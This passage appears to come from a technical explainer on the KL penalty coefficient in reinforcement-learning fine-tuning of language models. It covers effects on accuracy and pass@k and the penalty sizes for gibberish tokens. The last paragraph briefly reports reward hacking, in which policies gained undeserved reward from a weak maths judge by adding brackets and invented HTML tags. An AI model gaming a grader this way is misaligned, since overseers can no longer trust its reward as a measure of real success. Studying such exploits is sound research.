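### What a larger β buys and costs

At the exact optimum, a larger $\beta$ does not reduce concentration among equally rewarded answers, and it lowers accuracy. It can still help during training by pulling the policy back when updates have made A too dominant. It helps more when a reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, because a small $\beta$ turns small score differences into very uneven odds.

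How well a larger coefficient preserves abilities depends on which prompts and samples the penalty covers. In *The Choice of Divergence*, raising the coefficient on the Jensen–Shannon penalty from 0.01 to 0.2 raised pass@16 on BIRD from 68.1% to 72.4%. One-attempt accuracy also rose, from 59.8% to 62.8%, because the penalty covered only prompts that the model had nearly mastered. When the penalty covered all prompts, pass@16 reached 76.6%, above the original model, but one-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO without a penalty. With the usual penalty on every prompt, the model learned less than under DAPO once the coefficient exceeded 0.02.

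Even a small coefficient can be enough to prevent degenerate text, because long gibberish is extremely unlikely under the reference. Suppose a policy always writes the same 100 random tokens, each with a reference log-probability of −8. Its reverse KL is 800 nats, so the penalty at $\beta = 0.01$ is 8 units of reward, far more than a 0/1 reward can offset. At $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is 0.8, so the gibberish would still increase the objective if it turned a certain failure into a certain success.

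Short pieces of nonsense incur a much smaller penalty. Five such tokens in an otherwise normal answer add 40 nats, which is a penalty of 0.4 units of reward at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.04 at $\beta = 0.001$. The extra brackets and invented HTML tags that earned undeserved reward from a weak maths judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments are examples. A coefficient large enough to rule them out may also prevent the model from learning rare but useful ways of reasoning.
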